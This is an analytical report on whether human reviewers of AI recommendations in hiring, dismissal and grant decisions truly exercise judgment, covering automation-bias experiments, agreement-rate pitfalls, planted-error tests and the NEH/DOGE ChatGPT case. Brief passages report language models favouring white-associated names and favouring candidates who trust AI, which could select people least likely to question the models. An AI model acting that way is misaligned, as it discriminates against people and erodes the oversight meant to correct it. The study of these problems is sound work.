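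Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. In robotics, sensors send information to an operator, who sends commands back. A system that recommends decisions has no such loop, so the phrase doesn't explain what the person does. They advise readers who see the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice exercise independent judgment "fictional human oversight", and recommends explicit tests of reviewers' power. An employer could run such a test by slipping recommendations it knows to be wrong into a manager's queue.

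Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, also argue, drawing on policing, that a reviewer can usefully check a risk score because the reviewer knows things about the case that the tool does not. A language model instead writes the whole analysis, and to find a mistake in it the reviewer must already know the right analysis or work it out again. The system therefore saves reviewers work only if they do not really check its analysis.

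This argument is too strong for mistakes that appear in the memo itself, because a manager can check a list of late arrivals against the time clock much faster than anyone could write the memo. The argument is more persuasive about omissions, such as when the memo leaves out a colleague's equally frequent lateness.

### Formula and judgment

The defenders' evidence comes largely from psychologists who have compared two ways of combining facts about a person. Grove and Meehl (1996) describe both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The "clinical" method relies on human judgment, sometimes after discussion with others, while the "mechanical" method uses an explicit procedure, such as an equation. The procedure can be as simple as adding up a candidate's scores, provided that it treats every candidate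 the same way. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate than clinical ones on average across studies of health and behaviour.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) provides the most relevant figures for employers. It pooled 17 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted how applicants would do at work or in education, and measured how closely the predictions matched the results, using a correlation where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. A formula fitted to one group of people usually predicts less well for the next, so the paper also gives a stricter estimate that allows for this.

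| Outcome predicted | Samples | Expert judgment | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the result for job performance as an improvement of more than 50%. On the strictest estimate, the improvement is still large, at about 43%, but the formula's advantage in predicting advancement disappears. Both methods also leave most of the variation in job performance unexplained. The squared correlations show that the formula accounts for about 19% of it and the experts for about 8%. A formula can therefore predict much better than a manager and still be wrong about many individuals.

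The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and the organisations and, in many of the studies, had more information about the candidates than the formula did. Their main weakness was inconsistency, since they gave the same fact more weight for one candidate than for another. Earlier researchers had found that a formula derived from an expert's own past judgments predicts better than the expert does.

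The researchers still see a role for experts, who are good at collecting information. They suggest letting experts make limited adjustments to a formula's result and having them record their reasons. *In hiring, algorithms beat instinct* (Kuncel, Klieger and Ones, 2014) recommends that employers use an algorithm to narrow the field and let people make the final choice. This approach is riskier in a layoff than in hiring, because managers may never look at the people the software wrongly left off the shortlist for dismissal.

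### Predicting performance and proving misconduct

None of these samples concerned dismissal. The evidence is most relevant to redundancies, where an employer may legitimately ask who is likely to perform best in the remaining jobs. But the employer is then comparing people it has already hired and watched at work, whereas most of the studies concerned candidates and applicants.

Misconduct cases are about what one person did on a particular occasion. When the firefighter Jacob Johnson said he had swallowed his mother's pill by mistake, the official had to decide whether to believe him. A formula might estimate how often people who fail a drug test have an innocent explanation, but Johnson was entitled to a decision about his own explanation. A formula is more useful for choosing the penalty once the facts are clear, because it can show how the employer treated similar cases.

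Not every AI recommendation is a formula in the psychologists' sense, either. A language model that reads a personnel file and writes an opinion may weigh the same fact differently from one file to the next. At Andon Market, the handbook's rule on unexcused lateness was much closer to a formula than Luna was. Luna enforced that rule unevenly, which is the kind of inconsistency the studies found in human experts.

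Research since 2013 has also found biases in language models themselves. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found that models screening résumés favoured names associated with white people in 85% of cases. In simulations for *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), models tended to prefer candidates who expressed trust in AI, even when this had nothing to do with the job. Simulated boards made up of such candidates approved flawed proposals more readily. If real employers used models to hire this way, they could gradually select the people least likely to question the models.

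### Whether an audit answers the charge of bias

Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, challenges the assumption that replacing human judgment removes human prejudice. Her leading example is Amazon, whose engineers built 500 computer models to find promising job candidates by looking for some 50,000 terms in past résumés. Most of those résumés came from men, and the system marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned it. Ajunwa also quotes instructions from Unicru, a maker of hiring software, that encouraged employers to "clone your best people". An employer with few women among its top salespeople would reproduce that imbalance by following this advice.

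Her argument exposes a weakness in the performance studies, some of which measured success by supervisors' ratings. A formula can predict a prejudiced supervisor's ratings very well. If the seed company in *Shager* had trained software on John Lehnst's assessments, the software might have learned to rate older salesmen as he did, but more consistently.

Defenders answer that a formula, unlike a manager's intuition, can be audited. An auditor can run the same file twice with only the person's sex changed, or compare results across thousands of people. Ajunwa concedes in a footnote that Amazon's system showed the disparity in concrete numbers, which could make it easier to challenge in law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes such a method for testing individual decisions. The paper recommends sending suspicious results to a human reviewer, so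 even the audit depends partly on the person whose judgment is in dispute. It also reports that a threshold for flagging bias tuned on one dataset worked poorly on another.

Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can audit a general-purpose model as thoroughly as a narrow tool, because the model's bias may lie in its wording. It might describe one employee as "aggressive" and another as "distressed" for the same behaviour. An audit can miss this, and its results may not hold for the next version of the model. But a recommendation to dismiss or retain someone is still a definite answer that an auditor can count, whatever the wording of the explanation.

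The greater difficulty is that employers need not check their software for unequal effects. Ajunwa proposes that courts treat a failure to audit hiring software and correct its unequal effects as initial evidence of intent to discriminate, which the employer would then have to rebut. If courts extended this to dismissals, it would help workers whose claims fail because nobody can show that software had a motive. It would also give employers a reason to produce test results, which Workday has so far withheld as privileged.

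### What each view predicts about reviewers

Green agrees with Kuncel and colleagues that people often make a good recommendation worse when they depart from it. They disagree about what to do when nobody has tested the reviewers. Green would have people decide alone, which the performance studies suggest is often the less accurate choice.

If the sceptics are right, reviewers will reject few of the wrong recommendations they see, even when they have the authority to reject them. Training and explanations will help only a little. Reviewers may also become less careful as the tool improves, as some experienced recruiters did in a study cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). If Relins and Birks are right, a wrong recommendation should be harder to catch when it comes with a persuasive written argument. A high rate of agreement with the tool would not prove the sceptics right, because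 a careful reviewer will also approve most of what an accurate tool recommends.

If the defenders are right, managers will make more accurate and consistent decisions with recommendations than without them, and will do best when they can change the result only within limits. An experiment can test this only if some managers receive no recommendation. If the EDPS's milder position is right, the design of the review will matter. In one promising design, which Green also mentions, reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation.

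Recommendations could improve decisions even if human approval proves little. Suppose managers deciding alone get 20 cases in 100 wrong, and a tool gets five wrong. Reviewers who approve everything the tool recommends will make far fewer mistakes than the managers did, but they will catch none of the tool's five. If most of those five mistakes involve people who took medical leave, the employer's decisions could be more accurate overall and still break the law.

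## Whether reviewers judge for themselves: the experiments

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, when Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested people in simulated cockpits. They distinguished *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on a system's wrong advice, from *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem that the system failed to flag. People who flew with an automated aid made both. They followed instructions that the instruments contradicted, and they missed events that people without the aid noticed from the instruments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

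In a removal case, a manager makes an error of commission by approving the dismissal of someone who should have stayed. Errors of omission are harder to notice. A manager may read an accurate memo about an employee's absences and never learn that some of them were medical leave.

Very few experiments are about dismissal, although managers already use AI for it. In *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*, a July 2026 survey, 59% of 1,000 US managers said they used AI to help choose whom to lay off, and two in five said they had let it make a layoff decision without human review. The survey is weak evidence because the company behind it sells résumé templates and polled only managers who already used AI at work.

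Most of the evidence on personnel decisions therefore comes from hiring, and it may not apply to removals. A manager who has worked with an employee for years knows far more about them than a recruiter learns from a résumé, and so has more grounds for doubting a recommendation. A wrongly dismissed employee is also more likely to complain than a wrongly rejected applicant, who rarely finds out what happened. But an executive who approves a mass layoff may never have met the people on the list, and so is in much the same position as a recruiter screening résumés.

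### Teachers' contracts in the Netherlands

Three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands and published in 2023 come closest to testing a removal decision. Participants decided which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction of the teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. People were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in the first study, which had 605 participants, or in the second, which had 904.

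The second study also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed the prediction more readily when it gave a low rating to a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*, and it is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to remove bias.

The third study tested 1,345 civil servants. They did not defer more to the algorithm either, but they showed no selective adherence. The researchers ran this study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm that used nationality. They suggest the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but civil servants may differ from other people in other ways, and some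 may have guessed the purpose of the study.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported finding no automation bias, but they tested for something narrower than the term usually means. They compared an algorithm with a human expert, so participants who trusted both too much would have produced the same result. The studies suggest that an AI recommendation influences a decision about as much as an expert's does. If so, courts have a good reason to apply the rules they developed for human recommenders to software.

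### Biased advice about job applicants

Kyra Wilson of the University of Washington had earlier measured racial bias in models that screen résumés. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct such bias. They gave 528 online participants in the United States a job description and five résumés, and four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). People in an earlier test had rated these four candidates' work histories about equally good. The fifth résumé was for a different job. Participants could not choose equally from the two main groups unless they also chose the fifth candidate.

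Participants made their first choice without advice. In the other rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased system recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table gives the estimated probability that participants chose more white candidates than candidates from the other group.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
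|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 9% | 14% |

When the system was moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at a rate that did not differ significantly from the system's. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still mostly followed it. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices. For high-status jobs, they were about 45% less likely to favour white candidates when the system recommended only non-white candidates than when they had no advice.

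Inattention does not explain these results, because Wilson and colleagues excluded the 345 of 2,300 rounds in which participants chose the obviously unqualified candidate. A more serious objection is that participants had little reason to reject the advice. All the recommended candidates were qualified, and someone choosing three people from four equally good ones may sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie. Each participant also saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, so the pattern was hard to spot. The experiment shows that reviewers pass on a system's bias, but not that they ignore evidence against a recommendation. However, redundancy rounds involve many such ties, since a manager may have to choose among several people with similar records.

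The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a different result when it tested professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done it well. The researchers warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

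The professionals followed the advice much less than the American participants did. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers describe this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

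The generic AI still changed who got the job or loan. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the research for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. Reviewers who often reject a system's advice can therefore still pass on its bias if they reject its unbiased recommendations as often as its biased ones.

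### When reviewers overrule the advice

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes five experiments on whether people notice that a particular recommendation is wrong, which neither hiring study tested. The 1,403 participants, who were students and human resources employees, received both correct and incorrect advice in a personnel selection task. They made worse decisions when the advice was incorrect, because they failed to dismiss it. As in the Dutch studies, it made little difference whether the advice supposedly came from an AI system or a person.

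The best evidence that reviewers can catch a system's mistakes comes from outside employment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-abuse hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override certain recommendations. They were trained, were making real decisions, and had other information about the family. A manager who sees only a ranking of employees has no comparable information to check it against.

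Judges also overrule algorithms often. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. In hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites research on 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a test's recommendations tended to hire worse employees.

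These findings partly support both the sceptics and the defenders of AI recommendations. Many reviewers fail to reject wrong advice, and many others reject good advice. The hotline staff did better because they overrode wrong scores more often than right ones. An employer who wants to know whether its managers can do the same needs to measure how often they override wrong recommendations and right ones separately.

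### Why agreement rates mislead

Employers and researchers often look at the *agreement rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers approve, but it doesn't reliably show whether reviewers judge for themselves. An invented example shows why critics of an employer could be wrong to treat a rate of 95% as proof of rubber-stamping, and why the employer could be wrong to cite a rate of 60% as proof of careful review.

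Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 should be removed. A tool flags 40 of those 50, along with 38 people who should stay. Reviewers approve 95% of the correct flags, so the company rightly removes 38 people. The number of wrongful removals depends on the reviewers' *error-catching rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that they reject. If they catch 25% of the wrong flags, they approve 28.5 of them on average, and 43% of the 66.5 total removals are wrong. If they catch 80%, they approve 7.6 wrong flags on average, and 17% of the removals are wrong.

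The careless reviewers in the first case agree with the tool 85% of the time, and the careful reviewers in the second agree 58% of the time. But suppose the company buys a better tool, which flags the same 40 people and only four others. The careful reviewers then agree with it 88% of the time, more often than the careless reviewers agreed with the bad tool.

| Wrong flags | Error-catching rate | Removals | Wrong removals | Agreement rate |
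|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 25% | 66.5 | 28.5 (43%) | 85% |
| 38 | 80% | 45.6 | 7.6 (17%) | 58% |
| 4 | 25% | 41.0 | 3.0 (7%) | 93% |
| 4 | 80% | 38.8 | 0.8 (2%) | 88% |

The general relationship is:

agreement rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)

*p* is the share of recommendations that are correct, *a* is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers approve, and *c* is the error-catching rate. We cannot work out *c* from the agreement rate alone, because many combinations of the three numbers produce the same rate. When *p* is close to 1, *c* has almost no effect on the agreement rate. With the better tool, for example, careless and careful reviewers differ by only about two approvals in 44.

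The example may overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because it assumes that they catch the same share however rare errors are, and people may check less carefully once a tool is usually right. The example also leaves out errors of omission. The tool misses ten people who merit removal, and reviewers who look only at flagged staff will never find them. Someone who loses their job can then fairly complain that a colleague with the same record kept theirs.

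Researchers sometimes rely on the agreement rate too. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, though it reported their accuracy separately. Other experiments record each person's choice before showing the advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains that otherwise, when a worker's choice matches the recommendation, nobody can tell whether the worker followed it or reached the same answer alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this design with members of the US Military Academy and the general public. Participants first classified an aircraft, then saw a right or wrong recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could change their answer. A change from a right answer to a wrong one is much better evidence of automation bias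 than agreement.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An employer can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones. A planted case might attribute another employee's complaint to the person under review, or count approved leave as absence. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos used a similar design with 1,339 teachers in Greece, as Silicon Canals describes. The teachers checked a piece of graded work that had received five points but was worth eight by the exercise's own arithmetic, and the screen showed everything they needed to find the mistake.

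Even a small test of this kind can distinguish very good reviewers from very poor ones. If a manager catches 5 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 49%. For a manager who catches 16 of 20, it is about 56% to 94%. A company would need many more planted cases to tell a reviewer who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 70%. Alternatively, it could combine the results of several managers who work under the same conditions.

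The employer must also count how often reviewers reject well-supported recommendations, because a manager who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The planted errors should be about as hard to find as real ones, and reviewers should not be able to tell the two apart. The employer must make sure nobody loses a job because a manager approved a planted case. The safest method is to use fictional employees or altered copies of old files.

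Planted errors work best when they are factual. An unfair penalty is much harder to plant, because people may reasonably disagree about whether a final warning would have been enough. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for European law, under which overseers must protect fundamental rights as well as check accuracy. It is hard to show that automation bias changed a decision if nobody can establish what the unbiased decision would have been. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias. An expert witness would have a stronger basis for an opinion if the employer had tested its own reviewers.

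Even where there is no agreed right answer, an employer can measure the influence of the advice by giving the same files to two randomly chosen groups of managers and showing the recommendations to only one group. If managers who see no recommendation order dismissal in 30% of cases, and those who see a recommendation to dismiss order it in 70%, the recommendation has a large effect, though the comparison would not show which group was right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* also recommends comparing advice given without reasons with advice that cites its evidence, and measuring decision time, the rate of corrections and the seriousness of errors.

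### What helps reviewers

*Cognitive forcing functions* are interface features meant to make reviewers think before they accept advice, for example by asking them to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) lists them among the attempts to reduce over-reliance. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so managers may press their employer to remove those features. The participants were also choosing ingredients for meals, which is very different from deciding whether to dismiss someone.

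Recording a view first also helps in removal cases because it creates evidence of what the manager thought before seeing the recommendation, much as the successive drafts did in *Ramphal*. A manager who first wrote "final warning" and then approved dismissal would have to explain the change.

A related method divides the decision into smaller questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. When people saw the model's top two answers, they did much better on the questions it had got right, but not meaningfully better on those it had got wrong. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show this pattern. Before opening the recommendation in a dismissal case, a manager could check how many late arrivals were unexcused,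 whether anyone had issued a written warning, and how the employer had treated others with similar records. At Andon Market, the first check would have shown that Luna had excused most of the late arrivals.

Explanations have helped less. Three of the five personnel selection experiments tested heatmaps or charts that explained the AI's advice, and these did not make people less likely to follow wrong advice. Wilson and colleagues cite other research that found explanations more useful on difficult tasks. The difference may depend on whether an explanation makes the advice easier to check. For example, a manager can use a link to the time-clock entries to check whether the attendance data are right, but a chart that shows "attendance" as the main factor doesn't help with that.

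Warnings and bias training have not proved reliable either. The European professionals knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them. Before screening résumés, some of Wilson's participants took an *implicit association test*, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They were up to 13 percentage points more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift also concerned stereotypes rather than obedience to the AI, so the test might do little against a tool biased in an unfamiliar way.

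Reviewers also need enough time, and rejecting a recommendation should not take much more work than approving it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which time pressure appeared to increase over-reliance. Wilson's experiment cannot confirm this, because every participant had the same four-minute limit. There is more direct evidence about effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised data-labelling experiment in which the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. In many approval systems, a manager can approve with one click but must write a justification to refuse. An employer could require a short written reason for either choice.

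Most of this research used people with little at stake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that about half of the studies acknowledged the limits of using lay participants or tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. An experienced manager who has to tell a colleague in person that they have lost their job may take more care than an online volunteer. But the manager may also be busier, and may have already approved hundreds of the same system's recommendations without any apparent problem.

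Accountability seems to help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier research that found less automation bias among people who expected to answer to others for their decisions. Employers can weaken this effect through how they present a tool. Fortune (2026) reported on a Boston Consulting Group study of AI tools presented as "AI employees". Kropp, who discussed the findings with the magazine, said that people who worked with these tools became lazier because they felt able to shift accountability to the technology. The researchers found little sign of this among managers whose own organisations did not already treat AI as a member of staff.

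The effect of accountability probably also depends on whom the reviewer answers to. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. A manager who expects to explain a dismissal to an independent appeal panel has a reason to look for mistakes in the recommendation, whereas one who reports to an executive with a target for job cuts has a reason to approve it.

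## Who made the decision when one party recommends and another signs

A manager who approves a bad recommendation without checking it has still made a decision, though a careless one. In other cases, the recommender controls the outcome and the person with the legal power to decide only signs. To tell these situations apart, judges have considered who had legal authority to decide, who actually controlled the result, and how heavily the signer relied on the recommendation. The answer can depend on which test a judge applies, even on the same facts. The most detailed public record of such a dispute comes from an American case about research grants.

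### How the humanities grants ended

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, museums, archives and teaching. In the first three days of April 2025, letters bearing the name of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant-holders sued. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them without a trial on 7 May 2026, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

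President Trump had told agencies in January 2025 to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. In February he ordered agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office created to cut spending. NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and similar subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

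On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He submitted the short description of each grant with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and to explain its answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion, old recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and the restoration of a Dutch colonial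 house in Albany.

Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet as "DEI rationales", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the lists to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job and that some of the rationales made no sense.

On 31 March, Fox wrote to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald had the legal power to decide, but by the time he replied the next day, he was making recommendations to his advisers. He wrote that there was "no justification" for cancelling a grant if its rationale showed no DEI component, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision".

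Fox and Cavanaugh rejected McDonald's recommendation. Fox drafted the termination letters and sent them from an email account outside the agency. Each letter ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald". McDonald said he had not typed this and presumed that DOGE staff had. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40, including projects on the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

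### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon held first that the terminations were *ultra vires*, or beyond the legal powers of the people who ordered them. Courts rarely accept such claims, because the challenger must show that officials plainly exceeded their authority and that no other adequate remedy exists. Congress had given NEH's chairperson the power to fund projects and had given DOGE no power over grants. A federal regulation lets an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, as far as the law allows, but that power belongs to the agency. The president's orders could not give it to DOGE, because an executive order can direct how officials use their existing powers but cannot create new ones. The orders also gave DOGE only an advisory role, and the government had told the Supreme Court, in a dispute over access to DOGE's records, that the office's authority was "purely advisory".

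The government therefore had to argue that McDonald had made the decision. He testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon gave his testimony little weight because it contradicted his email, and because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. Two other NEH officials had told grant-holders at the time that DOGE had ended their awards. She called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf" and concluded that he had decided only to let his name appear on the letters.

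This part of the ruling may be the most vulnerable on appeal, because judges normally leave conflicting testimony for a trial. The government could also argue that an agency head who knowingly lets others send letters in his name has adopted their decision, even if he preferred a different one. The best reply is that a person can adopt a decision only if he is free to refuse it. Fox had told McDonald that DOGE would carry out the plans by the end of the week, and asked only whether he was "no longer interested" in taking part. McDonald, who had looked at enough of the evidence to disagree, was therefore in a different position from the official in the *Morgan* cases, who had the power to decide but allegedly did not look at the evidence.

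McMahon also found two violations of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government may choose which programmes to fund, but it may not withdraw grants for private scholarship because it dislikes the views expressed. DOGE had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it thought they related to DEI. McMahon also found that DOGE had discriminated on the basis of political association by targeting grants for their connection with the previous administration. She based this on a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" that Cavanaugh had sent McDonald, and on McDonald's understanding that the aim was a "clean slate".

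The government tried to blame ChatGPT for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE selected the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers. The government could not identify a single grant that Fox had kept because of a disagreement with ChatGPT's rationale.

The last ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by government. Fox's search terms and many of ChatGPT's explanations singled out projects by race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. ChatGPT classed a discussion series on Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a literature programme for veterans and residents in West Texas. Fox testified that a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He had done nothing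 to stop ChatGPT from discriminating. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI classifications as part of an official action, they become the government's own.

Only the *ultra vires* ground depends on who made the decision. If McDonald had studied DOGE's lists and freely chosen to follow them, the government would still have cancelled grants because of their viewpoint and the groups they concerned. The constitutional grounds therefore still apply when an agency's chairman has a real choice and accepts a discriminatory list.

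McMahon's legal conclusions rest on DOGE's lack of authority and on its reasons for cancelling the grants. She severely criticised the prompt and the rationales, but she didn't rule that an agency may never use ChatGPT to choose what to cancel. She also declined to exercise jurisdiction over claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions. If an agency head used similar software with lawful criteria and made the final choices, a challenger would need a different argument.

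McMahon declared that the terminations had no legal effect, so they were invalid in the strict sense. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* records that the government appealed on 6 July 2026. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the case as under consideration by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York.

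The grant-holders' free-speech argument has since received some support. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review *Trump v. Thakur*, in which another appeals court had found that cancelling University of California researchers' grants over DEI probably violated the First Amendment. Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants* notes that the order left the wider controversy unresolved. The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) adds that a different appeals court had lifted an injunction against the same executive orders. *Thakur* also doesn't help show whether McDonald or DOGE made the decision.

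### An adviser whom Congress chose

NEH's chairs relied heavily on advice long before DOGE arrived. By law, they must consult the National Council on the Humanities, which includes 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them. A chair normally may not approve or reject an application until the Council makes a recommendation, unless the Council takes unreasonably long. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs accepted these recommendations "more than 90 percent of the time" because they trusted the expert reviews behind them.

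McMahon described this practice without criticism, although nobody had challenged it and she did not have to rule on it. It is a good example of lawful reliance, since Congress gave the Council its role and left the chair free to disagree. A chair who follows nearly every recommendation under that arrangement is still the decision-maker. The Council differed from DOGE in what happened when the chair objected. The rate of agreement alone could not distinguish them, because McDonald objected to only some of DOGE's proposed cancellations.

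The quality of the advice matters less to this question than one might expect. Outside experts and NEH staff reviewed applications before the Council made its recommendations, whereas ChatGPT saw only short descriptions. The Council's advice was therefore much safer to follow, but its legal role did not come from that review. If DOGE had hired distinguished historians to read every application, it would still have had no power to overrule the chairman.

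The case is only a partial guide to dismissals. The people who lost grants were not NEH employees, and the civil service rules on notice, reply and a deciding official did not apply to them. The Council's role also concerned new awards rather than cancellations. But legislatures often name the person who may dismiss public employees, just as Congress named the person who could award these grants, so the same argument about authority can be made when someone else takes over that person's choice.

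### When guidance is an order

A federal court applied this argument to jobs in *AFGE v. OPM* (2025), which unions and other groups brought over the dismissal of thousands of probationary federal employees. Most probationary employees are in their first year or two in a post and have few rights of appeal. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advises agencies on personnel matters, but each agency has the power to hire and dismiss its own staff. In February 2025, OPM told agencies that it had asked them to dismiss probationary employees they had not identified as mission-critical. It gave them only days to do so and supplied a template letter that attributed the dismissal to performance.

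OPM argued that it had offered guidance and the agencies had made the decisions. Judge William Alsup looked at how the agencies had understood the message. Officials at several agencies had told staff that OPM directed the dismissals, and the head of human resources at the Department of Veterans Affairs had told Congress much the same. The National Science Foundation had chosen to keep its probationary employees, then dismissed many of them after hearing from OPM. OPM's acting director had denied in a sworn declaration that the office directed the dismissals, but the government withdrew the declaration after Alsup ordered him to testify.

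OPM later revised its guidance to state that it was not directing agencies to dismiss anyone. A disclaimer can help an adviser if recipients see and believe it before they act, but this one came after the dismissals.

Agencies had some discretion because they could decide who was mission-critical, but they could use it only to make exceptions to a general instruction to dismiss. On a generous reading, this made them joint decision-makers. Similarly, a company might tell managers to remove everyone its software ranks in the bottom tenth, except a few people they can show are essential. The managers make real choices about the exceptions, but whoever set the rule has decided to remove everyone else.

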